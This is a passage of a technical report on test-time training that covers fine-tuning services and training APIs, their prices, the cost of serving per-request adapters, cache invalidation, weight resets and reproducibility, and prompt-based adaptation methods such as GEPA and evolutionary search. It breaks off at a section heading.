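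The biggest problem for test-time training is the wait before a fine-tuning job runs. OpenAI first validates the job's files and puts it in a queue. At Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, a job usually starts within a minute if hardware is free, and most start within an hour, but the company guarantees no maximum wait. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning job stuck in queued state*, an OpenAI customer describes waiting six to seven hours with fewer than 500 short examples. Another OpenAI customer, in *Finetuning waiting indefinitely*, saw one job finish within 15 minutes and another wait almost 24 hours a week later. People post on such forums when something goes wrong, so these waits are probably longer than usual.

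Even an hour's wait per job is too long for methods that take many small steps. Dynamic evaluation of a 32,000-token book in chunks of 128 tokens takes 250 gradient steps, each starting from the weights produced by the previous step. If every step were a separate job with an hour's wait, processing the book would take more than ten days.

The customer also has to use one of the provider's training objectives. OpenAI offers direct preference optimisation, among others, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists four settings for this method: the batch size, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. These settings do not let a customer apply TTT-Discover's objective or train only the matrices that produce queries.

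A managed training job is more useful when a customer has many questions on the same task. With hundreds of them, as in the BIG-Bench Hard experiments, the customer might accept an hour's delay. But training once on prepared examples and reusing the model is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI was still expanding its fine-tuning service when it published *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). On 7 May 2026, it told customers that it would close the service in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's current retirement schedule, except for the October shutdown date, which comes from an earlier version, *Deprecations*.

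| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
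| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with models fine-tuned from them |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which leaves little time for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the last possible day will be usable for about eight days. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

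### Training APIs

A training API divides training into single steps and lets the customer decide what each one does. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, as announced in *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input*. The customer writes a program that holds the data and the training procedure, runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and sends instructions to the company's machines.

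A test-time update would take five calls for the invented grid puzzle, which has three demonstrations and six leave-one-out items. The call names come from Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*.

1. `create_lora_training_client` sets up a new LoRA adapter on a chosen model, such as Qwen3-8B.
2. `forward_backward` sends the six items and specifies the loss, here the ordinary next-token loss. The service runs the forward and backward passes and keeps the gradients.
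3. `optim_step` sends a learning rate, such as 0.0001, and the service updates the adapter.
4. `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client` saves the updated adapter and lets the program send it prompts.
5. `sample` sends the real puzzle and returns the answer.

The program can repeat the second and third calls as often as the user wants. It creates a new adapter for the next puzzle, so it doesn't need to reset anything.

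The same calls support most methods that add training steps to an existing model. In dynamic evaluation, the program alternates `forward_backward` and `optim_step` over the chunks of a document. The first call returns the loss before the second changes the weights, so the program scores each chunk before training on it. To train on rewards, the program samples several attempts, scores them on the user's machine, and sends them back with their advantages. TTT-Discover's main experiments used Tinker for this.

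### How a custom loss works

Tinker has built-in losses for next-token prediction and for training on rewards, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* explains. Users can also write their own. The service doesn't need to see the user's formula, because the two sides can divide the backward pass between them. The procedure, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions*, is as follows:

1. The service runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the user has specified.
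2. The user's program computes the loss and how much it would change if each log-probability were slightly higher.
3. The program sends these rates of change back.
4. The service uses them as weights in a simpler loss and runs the backward pass through the model.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France, and Paris is answer B. The model gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.20, and C and D 0.05 each, with the rest going to other tokens. The user wants a loss that compares only the four letters. Among those, B has half the probability, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The program sends back 0.25 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.125 each for C and D. The service then lowers

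0.25 ln P(A) − 0.5 ln P(B) + 0.125 ln P(C) + 0.125 ln P(D)

which raises the probability of B relative to the others. At the current weights, this sum has exactly the same gradient as the user's loss. The user has worked out the error at the model's output, and the service has carried it back through weights that the user never needs to see.

In Tinker, a custom loss requires 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and can take up to three times as long. A newer option runs a custom loss on the server in a single pass.

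None of the API calls used for a test-time update sends model weights to the user. Tinker lets customers download their trained weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, but this is a separate feature, so the owner of a closed model could offer gradient steps without the download. OpenAI's fine-tuning service already worked similarly, letting customers train versions of GPT-4o without receiving the weights.

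### Models, prices and competitors

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Its current range extends from Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters to Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion. Larger models are not always more expensive, because many of them use only some of their parameters for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists these prices per million tokens:

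| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Reading a prompt | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

Training once on a document of 100,000 tokens would cost about 4 cents with Qwen3-8B and $3.20 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reading the same document as a prompt costs $1 with GPT-6 Astra. Dynamic evaluation would cost more than training once, because the program has to send earlier text as context with each chunk. With chunks of 128 tokens and 2,048 tokens of context, it would send about 1.7 million tokens. If the service charged for all of them, the cost would be about 75 cents with Qwen3-8B and $54 with Kimi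 K3.1 Pro.

At these prices, a TTT-Discover run on gpt-oss-120b would cost about $700. The original estimate was $500 for the same number of tokens.

Several competitors have adopted the same design. Customers of Together AI's *Together Post-Training* write the training loop, and Together runs the hardware. Together's training server accepts `forward_backward` and `optim_step` as web requests and can train either an adapter or all the weights, according to Together AI's *API Reference*. Together's software also works with Tinker's interface, according to its *Client SDK Overview*. Baseten's Loops offers nearly identical calls.

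Fireworks AI sells training on shared machines and on machines reserved for one customer, and the reserved machines can train all of a model's parameters. As with Tinker, the user's machine computes any custom loss and Fireworks AI runs the backward pass. A user who needs more than a LoRA adapter therefore has alternatives to Tinker that don't require owning the hardware.

### What still requires the weights themselves

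A custom loss in Tinker can use only the log-probabilities of tokens. This rules out CURIO, which computes a bonus from the model's hidden states, and the method of Yuan and colleagues, which trains one layer's attention directly. Query-only training requires keeping a document's key-value cache while changing the query matrices, and Tinker's training interface has no call for that. TTT-E2E changes the architecture and pretraining as well as the test-time steps.

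Someone who has downloaded the weights can use all of these methods and doesn't depend on which models a service offers. Thinking Machines Lab removed Llama 3.1 8B from Tinker in June 2026, although many test-time training experiments had used the model. Anyone with a copy of its weights can still train it.

The main obstacle is hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, not counting the memory needed for training. Most users cannot run a model of that size themselves, so a training API gives them more access in practice than the right to download the model.

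| Interface | What goes in | What comes out | Examples | Test-time training by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts | Text | GPT-6 Astra, Claude | None |
| Text with token probabilities | Prompts | Text, with log-probabilities for its tokens | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | None, though the user can measure some losses |
| Managed fine-tuning | A file of examples and a few settings | Access to a stored model | OpenAI until 6 January 2027, Together AI | Training on a task's examples, if many questions share the task and can wait |
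| Training API | Data, loss and learning rate for each step | Losses, log-probabilities, generated text and saved weights | Tinker, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Training on examples, retrieved text, the document being read, or rewards |
| Downloadable weights | Anything the user's software can supply | Everything, including activations and gradients | Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-120b | All methods, if the user has the hardware |

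### Updates that the provider runs

With a training API, the user still runs the update in the sense that they choose the data, the loss and when to train, although the provider's machines compute it. A provider could also make those choices itself. Behind an ordinary text interface, it might take gradient steps on a customer's document, answer with the changed weights and then restore the original weights. The entry in the table's last column would still be "None" for such a service.

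OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra does not describe test-time training. The features and tools it lists include prompt caching, file search and web search, but nothing that updates the weights on a request. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the service, because a provider need not advertise the technique and a customer could not easily detect it. If the model answered better after reading a long document, attention to the text in the prompt could explain the improvement just as well.

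OpenAI offers fixed versions of its models so that they behave consistently. An update that persisted across customers' requests would undermine that consistency, but one that was reset after each request might not. Hosted models with delta-rule layers, such as Qwen3.5, update fast weights as they process input, but the provider adds no training step.

Customers would have little control over training run by the provider. With a training API, a customer who has ten worked examples of a task can turn them into leave-one-out items, which worked much better on BIG-Bench Hard than training on each example separately. A provider that trained on every prompt as plain text would miss most of that benefit.

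### Why providers withhold access

OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for ending fine-tuning, and Anthropic gives none in its statement that it doesn't offer fine-tuning. OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, which explains the end of GPT-4o but not the lack of fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra. The three most likely reasons are therefore inferences.

One motive for these limits is to protect the model. Token probabilities contain more information than text alone, so they would help a competitor train an imitation. OpenAI clearly guards some of its models' output, since developers who want to carry a model's reasoning over to a later request can receive it only in encrypted form. But this motive doesn't explain very well why providers refuse to run training steps, since running them doesn't require releasing any weights.

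Cost is another possible reason. Serving everyone from one set of weights is cheaper than serving each customer a different set. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guesses that OpenAI closed its service to save money. Other companies, such as Tinker and its competitors, are willing to sell this kind of service, but it may not be the best use of OpenAI's hardware.

Safety review may be the hardest problem. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and restricts some cybersecurity uses to approved customers. It tests the model before release, but a customer's training could change the tested behaviour. Saka's experiments showed that writing facts into a model's weights can make it worse at mathematics without changing its score on a test of general knowledge. A provider that allowed a new update for every request would have to check each update automatically or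 accept that some would have unexpected effects.

### A stronger frozen model or a weaker adaptable one

The strongest models are closed, so a user who wants to change a model's weights usually has to accept a weaker model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which uses an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro is available on Tinker, so users can take gradient steps on it without owning the machines to run it.

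For a weaker open model to overtake a stronger closed one, training has to add more than the closed model's lead when both have the same examples in their prompts. Suppose the closed model gets 80% of a user's questions right and the open one gets 70%. In the BIG-Bench Hard experiments, training on ten examples added an average of 7.3 points over prompting alone, which would leave the open model slightly behind. Some tasks gained 20 points or more, which would put it well ahead. But those results come from an 8-billion-parameter model, and Hübotter and colleagues found that a related kind of training helped less as models grew.

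Some customers have closed the gap by training models in advance. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that companies have trained models that beat the leading closed models at the companies' own tasks, including financial judgment and hardware design. Thinking Machines sells the training service and selected the examples, so they show that this is possible but not how often it happens. *One Year of Tinker* also reports that an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved its accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 63.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 70.6% with a form of self-distillation, but the comparison includes no closed model.

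On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Frieder's system, which uses a frozen open-weight model, beat GPT-6 Astra when Astra ran in the organisers' standard setup, but not when it ran with OpenAI's own software. At least on this test, then, the software around a model can matter more than the gap between open and closed models. A fair trial of test-time training should therefore compare the adapted open model with the best available system built on a closed one.

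Price can also affect the choice. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro on Tinker and about 60 times as much as gpt-oss-120b. If a program can check the answers, a user can generate about 60 attempts with gpt-oss-120b for the price of one attempt of the same length from GPT-6 Astra, or spend part of that money on training.

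## Serving a model whose weights differ by request

A provider that serves every user from one set of weights needs only one copy of the model in memory and can answer many requests at once. Test-time training gives each request different weights, which can raise the cost of serving slightly or a hundredfold, depending on how many weights change and where they are in the model.

### Why shared weights are cheap to serve

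A model first reads the prompt, processing its tokens in parallel, and then generates the answer one token at a time. To generate a token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic with each weight. It can therefore fetch the weights once and use them to generate the next token for many users. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a processor needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to work efficiently while generating, whereas a single prompt can keep it busy while reading.

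Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, 16 GB in all, and the processor reads 3.2 TB per second from memory. Reading the weights once takes 5 milliseconds. With one user, each read produces one token, so the model generates 200 tokens per second. With 100 users in a batch, each read produces 100 tokens, or 20,000 per second. If every user had a separate copy of the model, the processor would have to read 1.6 TB to produce those 100 tokens, and the total for all users would fall back to 200 tokens per second.

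### Memory for 1,000 users

A full copy of this 16 GB model for each of 1,000 users would take 16 TB. LoRA adapters are far smaller. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters for each 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 16.8 million parameters, or 34 MB. Adapters for 1,000 users take 34 GB, plus 16 GB for the shared model.

Training a model takes more memory than using it to answer requests. Zahirnia and colleagues put the extra memory for training all the weights at three times the size of the model, mainly for gradients and optimiser state. This matches the memory needed to store one gradient and Adam's two running averages for every weight, if they all use the same precision as the weights.

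| | One user, answering | One user, training | 1,000 users, answering | 1,000 users, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the weights | 16 GB | 64 GB | 16 TB | 64 TB |
| Adapter, not counting the shared model | 34 MB | 134 MB | 34 GB | 134 GB |

Zahirnia and colleagues reduced the overhead by training only the first matrix of each feed-forward network, about 30% of the parameters. This also scored better than training everything. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same share would cut the overhead from 48 GB to about 14 GB. They report that training 15% of the parameters would be enough, but their scores dropped sharply when they froze more than the lowest 40% of these matrices, which would leave about 18% of the parameters trainable.

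The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing just the input to each of the 32 layers takes 262 kB per token, or 262 MB for a training text of 1,000 tokens. That is about twice as much as the adapter, its gradients and its optimiser state together. InfiniLoRA lists the key-value cache for Llama 3 8B at 0.16 GB per 1,024 tokens, almost five times the size of the rank-16 adapter.

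Adapters are much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward network into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter for such a model usually has separate matrices for every expert. These figures from InfiniLoRA are for adapters of rank 64:

| Model | Type | Model weights | One adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
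| Llama 3 8B | Dense | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | Dense | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

Methods that change a model's ordinary weights need more memory per user than methods that train a small adapter. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model that Tandon and colleagues tested, 88 million weights change as the model reads. At 16 bits each, these weights take 176 MB per user, five times as much as the rank-16 adapter takes for a model ten times larger.

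### Batching requests with different adapters

A provider can merge an adapter into the model's weights, which adds no work per token but requires a whole copy of the model for that one adapter. To share the model, the system has to keep the adapters separate. It multiplies all the users' inputs by the shared matrix W in one operation, then computes BAx for each user with that user's A and B and adds the result. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the adapter computations do not fit into the same matrix product, so these systems use special programs that collect the right adapter for each row of the batch.

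The extra work is small. In the earlier example, 100 adapters of 34 MB add 3.4 GB to the 16 GB that the processor fetches for each step, so output falls from 20,000 to about 16,500 tokens per second. This estimate leaves out the key-value caches, and counting them would make the relative slowdown smaller.

Many systems now serve adapters this way. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviews 62 of them. vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs, can load and unload adapters while running and can batch requests that use different adapters. Serving large numbers of adapters is less well tested. The median system was tested with 20 adapters in its main experiment, and only ten systems were tested with 1,000 or more in any experiment, often with random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. Public adapters tend to be larger than the one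 in the example. Their median rank is also 16, but three quarters of them adapt seven matrices per layer. The median adapter for 8-billion-parameter models would take about 84 MB in 16-bit numbers.

Mixing adapters of different ranks also slows a system down, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). A provider that creates the adapters itself can avoid this by giving them all the same rank.

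Existing systems save memory by keeping only popular adapters on the processor and moving the rest elsewhere. This works because demand is uneven. In one production service that Kliukovkin cites, five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of the requests. An adapter trained for a single request has to stay in memory until the answer is finished, but there is no reason to keep it afterwards because no later request will use it.

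In InfiniLoRA's tests of an existing system with 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for a first token when only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate processors, which receive intermediate results from the main model and send back the adapters' contributions. On average, this tripled the number of requests the system could handle within its time limits.

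### Training on the same processors

These systems mostly treat an adapter as a finished file. During test-time training, the adapter is still changing, and the backward passes that update it compete with other users' requests for hardware.

*DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) combines training and serving on one processor. The forward pass of LoRA training is the same computation as reading a prompt, except that the system must save the intermediate results. DeltaServe therefore adds training examples to the batch of user requests. Before adding one, it predicts the delay and checks that user requests will still meet their time limits. The backward pass runs as a separate process that can pause after each layer when users need the processor.

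On a recorded workload from the cloud company Nutanix, DeltaServe met every time limit and trained 2.9 times as fast as an earlier system, LLMStation, which met 85% of the limits. DeltaServe relies on spare capacity, though, and Nutanix's service used only about 60% of its hardware in a typical 20-minute sample. If an adapter isn't needed until the next day, the provider can train it when demand is low. But if a user is waiting for the updated model to answer at peak load, the provider would have to delay that user or slow down others. DeltaServe's main experiment also used only one adapter, whereas a test-time training service might have to train hundreds at once.

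Kliukovkin found little research on how quickly a system can switch to a new version of an adapter or return to an old one. None of the 62 systems addresses performance isolation, which would stop one customer's heavy use from slowing down others.

### Caches from old weights

A weight update can make cached keys and values stale. Changing one layer alters its output, which is the input to the next layer, so the keys and values in every layer above it would differ if recomputed.

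Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, describe how the first cache layer affected by an update depends on which weights change. Changing the key or value matrix in layer s affects the cache from layer s upwards. Changing the query matrix, the attention output or the feed-forward network in layer s affects it only from layer s + 1, so changing any of these in the last layer leaves the whole cache valid.

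Updating only the last blocks therefore limits the recomputation. If a model has 36 blocks and only the feed-forward networks in the last nine, blocks 28 to 36, are updated, the caches in blocks 1 to 28 stay valid. To recompute the other caches, the system has to rerun blocks 28 to 36, a quarter of the full model, on the earlier text. It can start at block 28 only if it has saved every token's input to that block. For 32,768 tokens, these inputs take up 268 MB if each is a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers.

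Even so, frequent updates require a lot of computation. Suppose the system updates the weights after every 1,024 tokens of that text and then recomputes the cache for everything it has read. Over 32 updates, it would reprocess 541,000 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the text. Rerunning only the last quarter of the blocks reduces the computation to that of about four full readings.

Reusing the stale cache takes less computation than rebuilding it, but it can cancel out the benefit of training. Cao and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B through 32 successive updates. The model's score on HotpotQA rose from 7.1% to 16.4% with a fresh cache, but was 7.0% with the cache from before the updates. After four or fewer updates, the stale cache hardly changed the model's predictions, so reusing it might be acceptable for a method that takes only a few small steps.

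CacheReforge tries to recompute the cache only where changes to the adapter matter. For each layer, it tracks how far the adapter has moved since the system computed that layer's cache, and multiplies the distance by a sensitivity measured beforehand. If the result is too high, it recomputes the cache from the first affected layer up to the highest layer at risk. In a separate test with 32 updates, this took 5% of the computation needed to recompute every layer and gave a HotpotQA score of 9.1%, compared with 9.4% for a fresh cache and 8.0% for a stale one. The sensitivities are specific to a model, a task and a type of update, so the method is harder to use on unfamiliar requests.

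Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, repair the cache exactly, but only for adapters in the last block. For an input u, the key before position encoding is

key = Wu + BAu

The blocks below don't change, so neither does u. LiveLoRA also keeps A fixed and trains only B, so it can store Wu and Au for every token and multiply the new B by the stored Au when B changes. It does the same for the values, then recomputes the last block for the latest token only. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a text of 32,700 tokens, switching to new weights took 18 milliseconds, compared with 919 milliseconds for reprocessing the text.

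The overall saving was smaller, because generating text takes much longer than switching weights. With 8,192 tokens of history, LiveLoRA reduced the total time by 16% when updating every 32 tokens and by 4% when updating every 128. Huang and colleagues estimate that the extra bookkeeping outweighs the saving beyond about 600 tokens per update. They used random updates, so the experiments do not show whether adapting only the last block improves answers. The TTT-E2E results suggest that adapting one block might not be enough for long texts, since it failed to keep up with full attention in those experiments.

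Some methods avoid recomputing the cache because they are designed to use the old one. Query-only training adjusts the queries to work with the stored keys and values, although recomputing them with the new weights would change those in the higher layers. In the method of Feng and colleagues, each chunk of text keeps the keys and values computed with the model's weights at the time. The model's further training also works this way, so the model learns to use a cache from several versions of its weights.

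### How long the user waits

Methods that train on a separate dataset before answering delay the first token by seconds or minutes. Methods that update the weights while the model reads the input usually increase the reading time by a fraction. The reported times come from different models and hardware, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Reported time |
|---|---|
| An adapter for each ARC puzzle | About 7 minutes per puzzle, including the answer |
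| Training on 20 retrieved texts, smallest GPT-2 | 13 seconds to 12 minutes, on an older graphics card |
| Query-only training, 8 billion parameters | 20 seconds on top of 89, for 32,000 tokens |
| Dynamic evaluation of the last quarter of the blocks | 34% to 49% more reading time |
| In-Place TTT, 4 billion parameters | Almost no loss of reading speed |
| TTT-E2E, 760 million parameters | 0.0086 seconds per 1,000 tokens, including the update |

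Zahirnia and colleagues don't report how long their method takes, but its ten training passes over a document require roughly 30 times as much computation as reading the same chunks once. TTT-Discover takes the longest. Its scoring alone takes more than eight hours over 50 steps if all the attempts in a step run in parallel and use their full ten minutes.

For comparison, the InfiniLoRA tests set a limit of 0.25 seconds between the end of reading and the first token of the answer. A chatbot could not spend minutes training before each reply, but someone who submitted a hard programming problem might accept the delay.

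Updates can also interrupt an answer, as they do in TTT-E2E after every 1,000 generated tokens. Tandon and colleagues did not measure TTT-E2E's generation speed separately but estimated it from the speeds of ordinary generation and reading. Their estimate does not cover a busy service in which every user in the batch has different feed-forward weights.

### Resetting the weights between users

If the update is in a separate adapter, the system can reset the model by deleting the adapter. If the update changed the model's own weights, the system needs an untouched copy of the originals. Subtracting the update does not always restore them exactly, because computers round 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1 after rounding, and subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.996. Such errors could build up over many requests.

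The system also has to clear the optimiser's running averages and the key-value cache. Providers often save the cache for text that many requests share, such as a standard set of instructions. If one user's temporary weights produced that cache, the system must not reuse it for the next user. Cao and colleagues point out that existing systems identify a cache by its text and sometimes by its adapter, but not by the adapter's version. A system that reused an adapter's name after an update could therefore load a stale cache without detecting the mismatch.

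If a reset fails, the next user gets answers from weights trained on someone else's text. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at the end of each document. In Saka's experiments, one gradient step was not enough to store a fact, so a single missed reset after light training would be more likely to pass on a document's style than its details. The risk of leaking private information is greater with repeated training, or if several resets fail in a row.

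### Reproducing an answer

After test-time training, the provider no longer has the weights that produced an answer. If a customer complains the next day, the provider can't run the same model on the same prompt again, as it could with fixed weights.

Storing a 34 MB adapter for every answer would take 34 TB a day at a million answers a day, whereas the text of a million 10,000-token conversations would take about 40 GB. Stored adapters can also contain information from users' documents, so keeping them gives up some of the privacy that the reset provides.

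The provider could instead repeat the training with the original data, settings and random seed, but the result may not be identical. Kliukovkin cites a November 2026 paper which found that vLLM's program for LoRA multiplications can give different numbers for the same input. Small differences also arise when a system performs the same calculation in a different order. Huang and colleagues compared continuations from a repaired cache and from a full rereading, which should agree in exact arithmetic. The model's scores for possible next tokens differed by up to 5.6, although the highest-scoring token was always the same. In repeated training, each such difference would affect the next gradient step.

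An answer can also depend on a cache produced by several earlier versions of the weights, as it does with CacheReforge. To reproduce that answer, the provider would need to know the final adapter and which version produced each layer's cache.

### Testing weights that exist for one request

With test-time training, the model that responds to a user has different weights from the one the developer tested before release. Such updates can weaken the model's learned refusals. They can also damage other abilities. For example, writing facts into Qwen3-4B's weights made it worse at mathematics.

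Testing every temporary model would take a lot of compute. A check with 200 prompts and 100-token answers would generate 20,000 tokens, perhaps to approve a single 500-token answer. It would be more practical for the developer to test the update procedure before release, by running it on many sample inputs, including hostile ones, and checking the resulting weights. This would reduce the risk, but a user could still supply a text that leads to an update unlike any in the sample.

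Yu Sun, one of TTT-E2E's developers, considers the risk limited. In an interview with VentureBeat, Sun compared the model to a recurrent network "with a huge hidden state" and argued that a company comfortable with ordinary Transformers or recurrent networks should find it comparably stable. Ordinary models also have internal state that depends on the user's text, and nobody tests every possible state. The comparison is reasonable for TTT-E2E because its developers trained it with the updates and left part of each updated block fixed. It is weaker for a released model that someone later modifies with gradient steps, since the original developer never trained or tested it that way.

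Even for TTT-E2E, a safety test would have to run past 1,000 tokens, because the model takes its first gradient step only then. A test with short prompts and short answers would examine only the initial weights. Tandon and colleagues' models had no instruction tuning, so their experiments cannot show whether a model trained to refuse certain requests would still refuse them after the updates.

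## What can be adapted through prompts alone

A user who can only send text to a model can still change the prompt and the software that writes it. Every user gets the same model, so there are no temporary weights to serve, reset or test. Several methods now improve the prompt automatically from scored attempts, much as training uses them to improve weights.

### Examples, documents and running notes

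The simplest method is to put worked examples or documents found by a search before the question in the prompt. This works well for facts. In Saka's experiments, a model answered rephrased questions about a new fact more reliably when the fact was in its prompt than after 20 training passes on that fact.

Examples do less for long tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, used AppWorld, a test in which an agent runs errands by writing code that operates simulated apps such as email. Filling DeepSeek-V3.1's prompt with as many training examples as would fit raised its average score only from 42.4% to 46.0%. Their own method keeps a growing list of short notes instead:

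1. The model attempts a task, with the current notes in its prompt.
2. In a second role, it reads the record of the attempt and works out what helped and what went wrong.
3. In a third role, it turns these lessons into a few new notes.
4. An ordinary program adds the notes to the list, counts how often each one has helped or misled the model, and removes near-duplicates.

The notes raised the AppWorld score to 59.4%. The score was nearly as high (57.2%) when the model had no access to the correct answers, because it still received feedback on whether its code ran.

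The fourth step uses a program because models are bad at rewriting long notes. An earlier method had the model rewrite all its notes after each task. At one point the notes reached 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

Notes also depend on good feedback. In a test where a model labelled items in financial reports and adapted as it worked, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the model saw the correct label after each answer. Without the labels, accuracy fell to 67.3% because the model recorded false lessons. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of reusable instructions for agents. Instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models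 brought no measurable gain.

### Rewriting instructions from scored attempts

A second group of methods looks for better instructions before deployment. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used one, which needs a set of training tasks and a way to score the answers.

1. The system runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and records the reasoning, the scores and any error messages.
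2. A language model reads the record and rewrites the instructions.
3. The system tries the new prompt on the same tasks and drops it if the score does not improve.
4. Otherwise it scores the prompt on a separate set of validation tasks and adds it to a pool.
5. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation task.

The last step keeps prompts that solve tasks other prompts fail, even if their average scores are lower. If prompt A solves validation tasks 1 and 2 and prompt B solves only task 3, A has the higher average, but the system can still build on B. Across four tests with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3%, while always revising the prompt with the highest average raised it only to 54.9%.

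The resulting instructions can be specific. In one test, a system searches an encyclopedia twice to answer a question. The original prompt contained only a request for a second search query. The new one includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the second query should name the region.

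*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to output only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had previously been nearly right matched the key. The model also wrote a third less text. The gain is useful to anyone who needs answers in that form, but part of it does not reflect better mathematics.

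*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, adapts GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same problem against each other and uses the scores to update the weights. The training-free version instead has the model summarise five attempts, explain why some succeeded and others failed, and add, change or delete entries in a list of lessons. Three passes over 100 mathematics problems cost about $18. With a code interpreter, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME when the lessons were added to its prompt. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any problems did not help.

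### Evolutionary search with a frozen model

When a single problem justifies thousands of attempts, a user can keep improving the solution itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with programs. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and a scoring program. The system then picks earlier programs from a database, asks a language model to modify them, runs and scores the results, and stores the best correct ones. To avoid filling the database with near-copies, it can develop several populations separately or keep the best program of each type.

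The model's output can also be a program that searches for solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this "search mode" and uses it for most of its problems. Calling a language model takes a lot of compute, but a search program it has written can test huge numbers of candidates with little compute.

Users can also do this without Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to find grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. Because long searches produce long prompts, *AgentDiscover* (2026) regularly clears the agent's context and lets a fresh agent look up earlier attempts. This saves money and helps the agent find new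 ideas.

GEPA can work in a similar way if it trains on the tasks the user wants to solve. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for an AMD processor and measured how much of the processor's vector hardware the programs used. The average was 4.3% with up to ten rounds of ordinary revision and 30.5% with GEPA. A single prompt that GEPA found, reused for all the programs, reached 26.9%, so most of the improvement came from general lessons about the processor.

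### Training a small model to help a closed one

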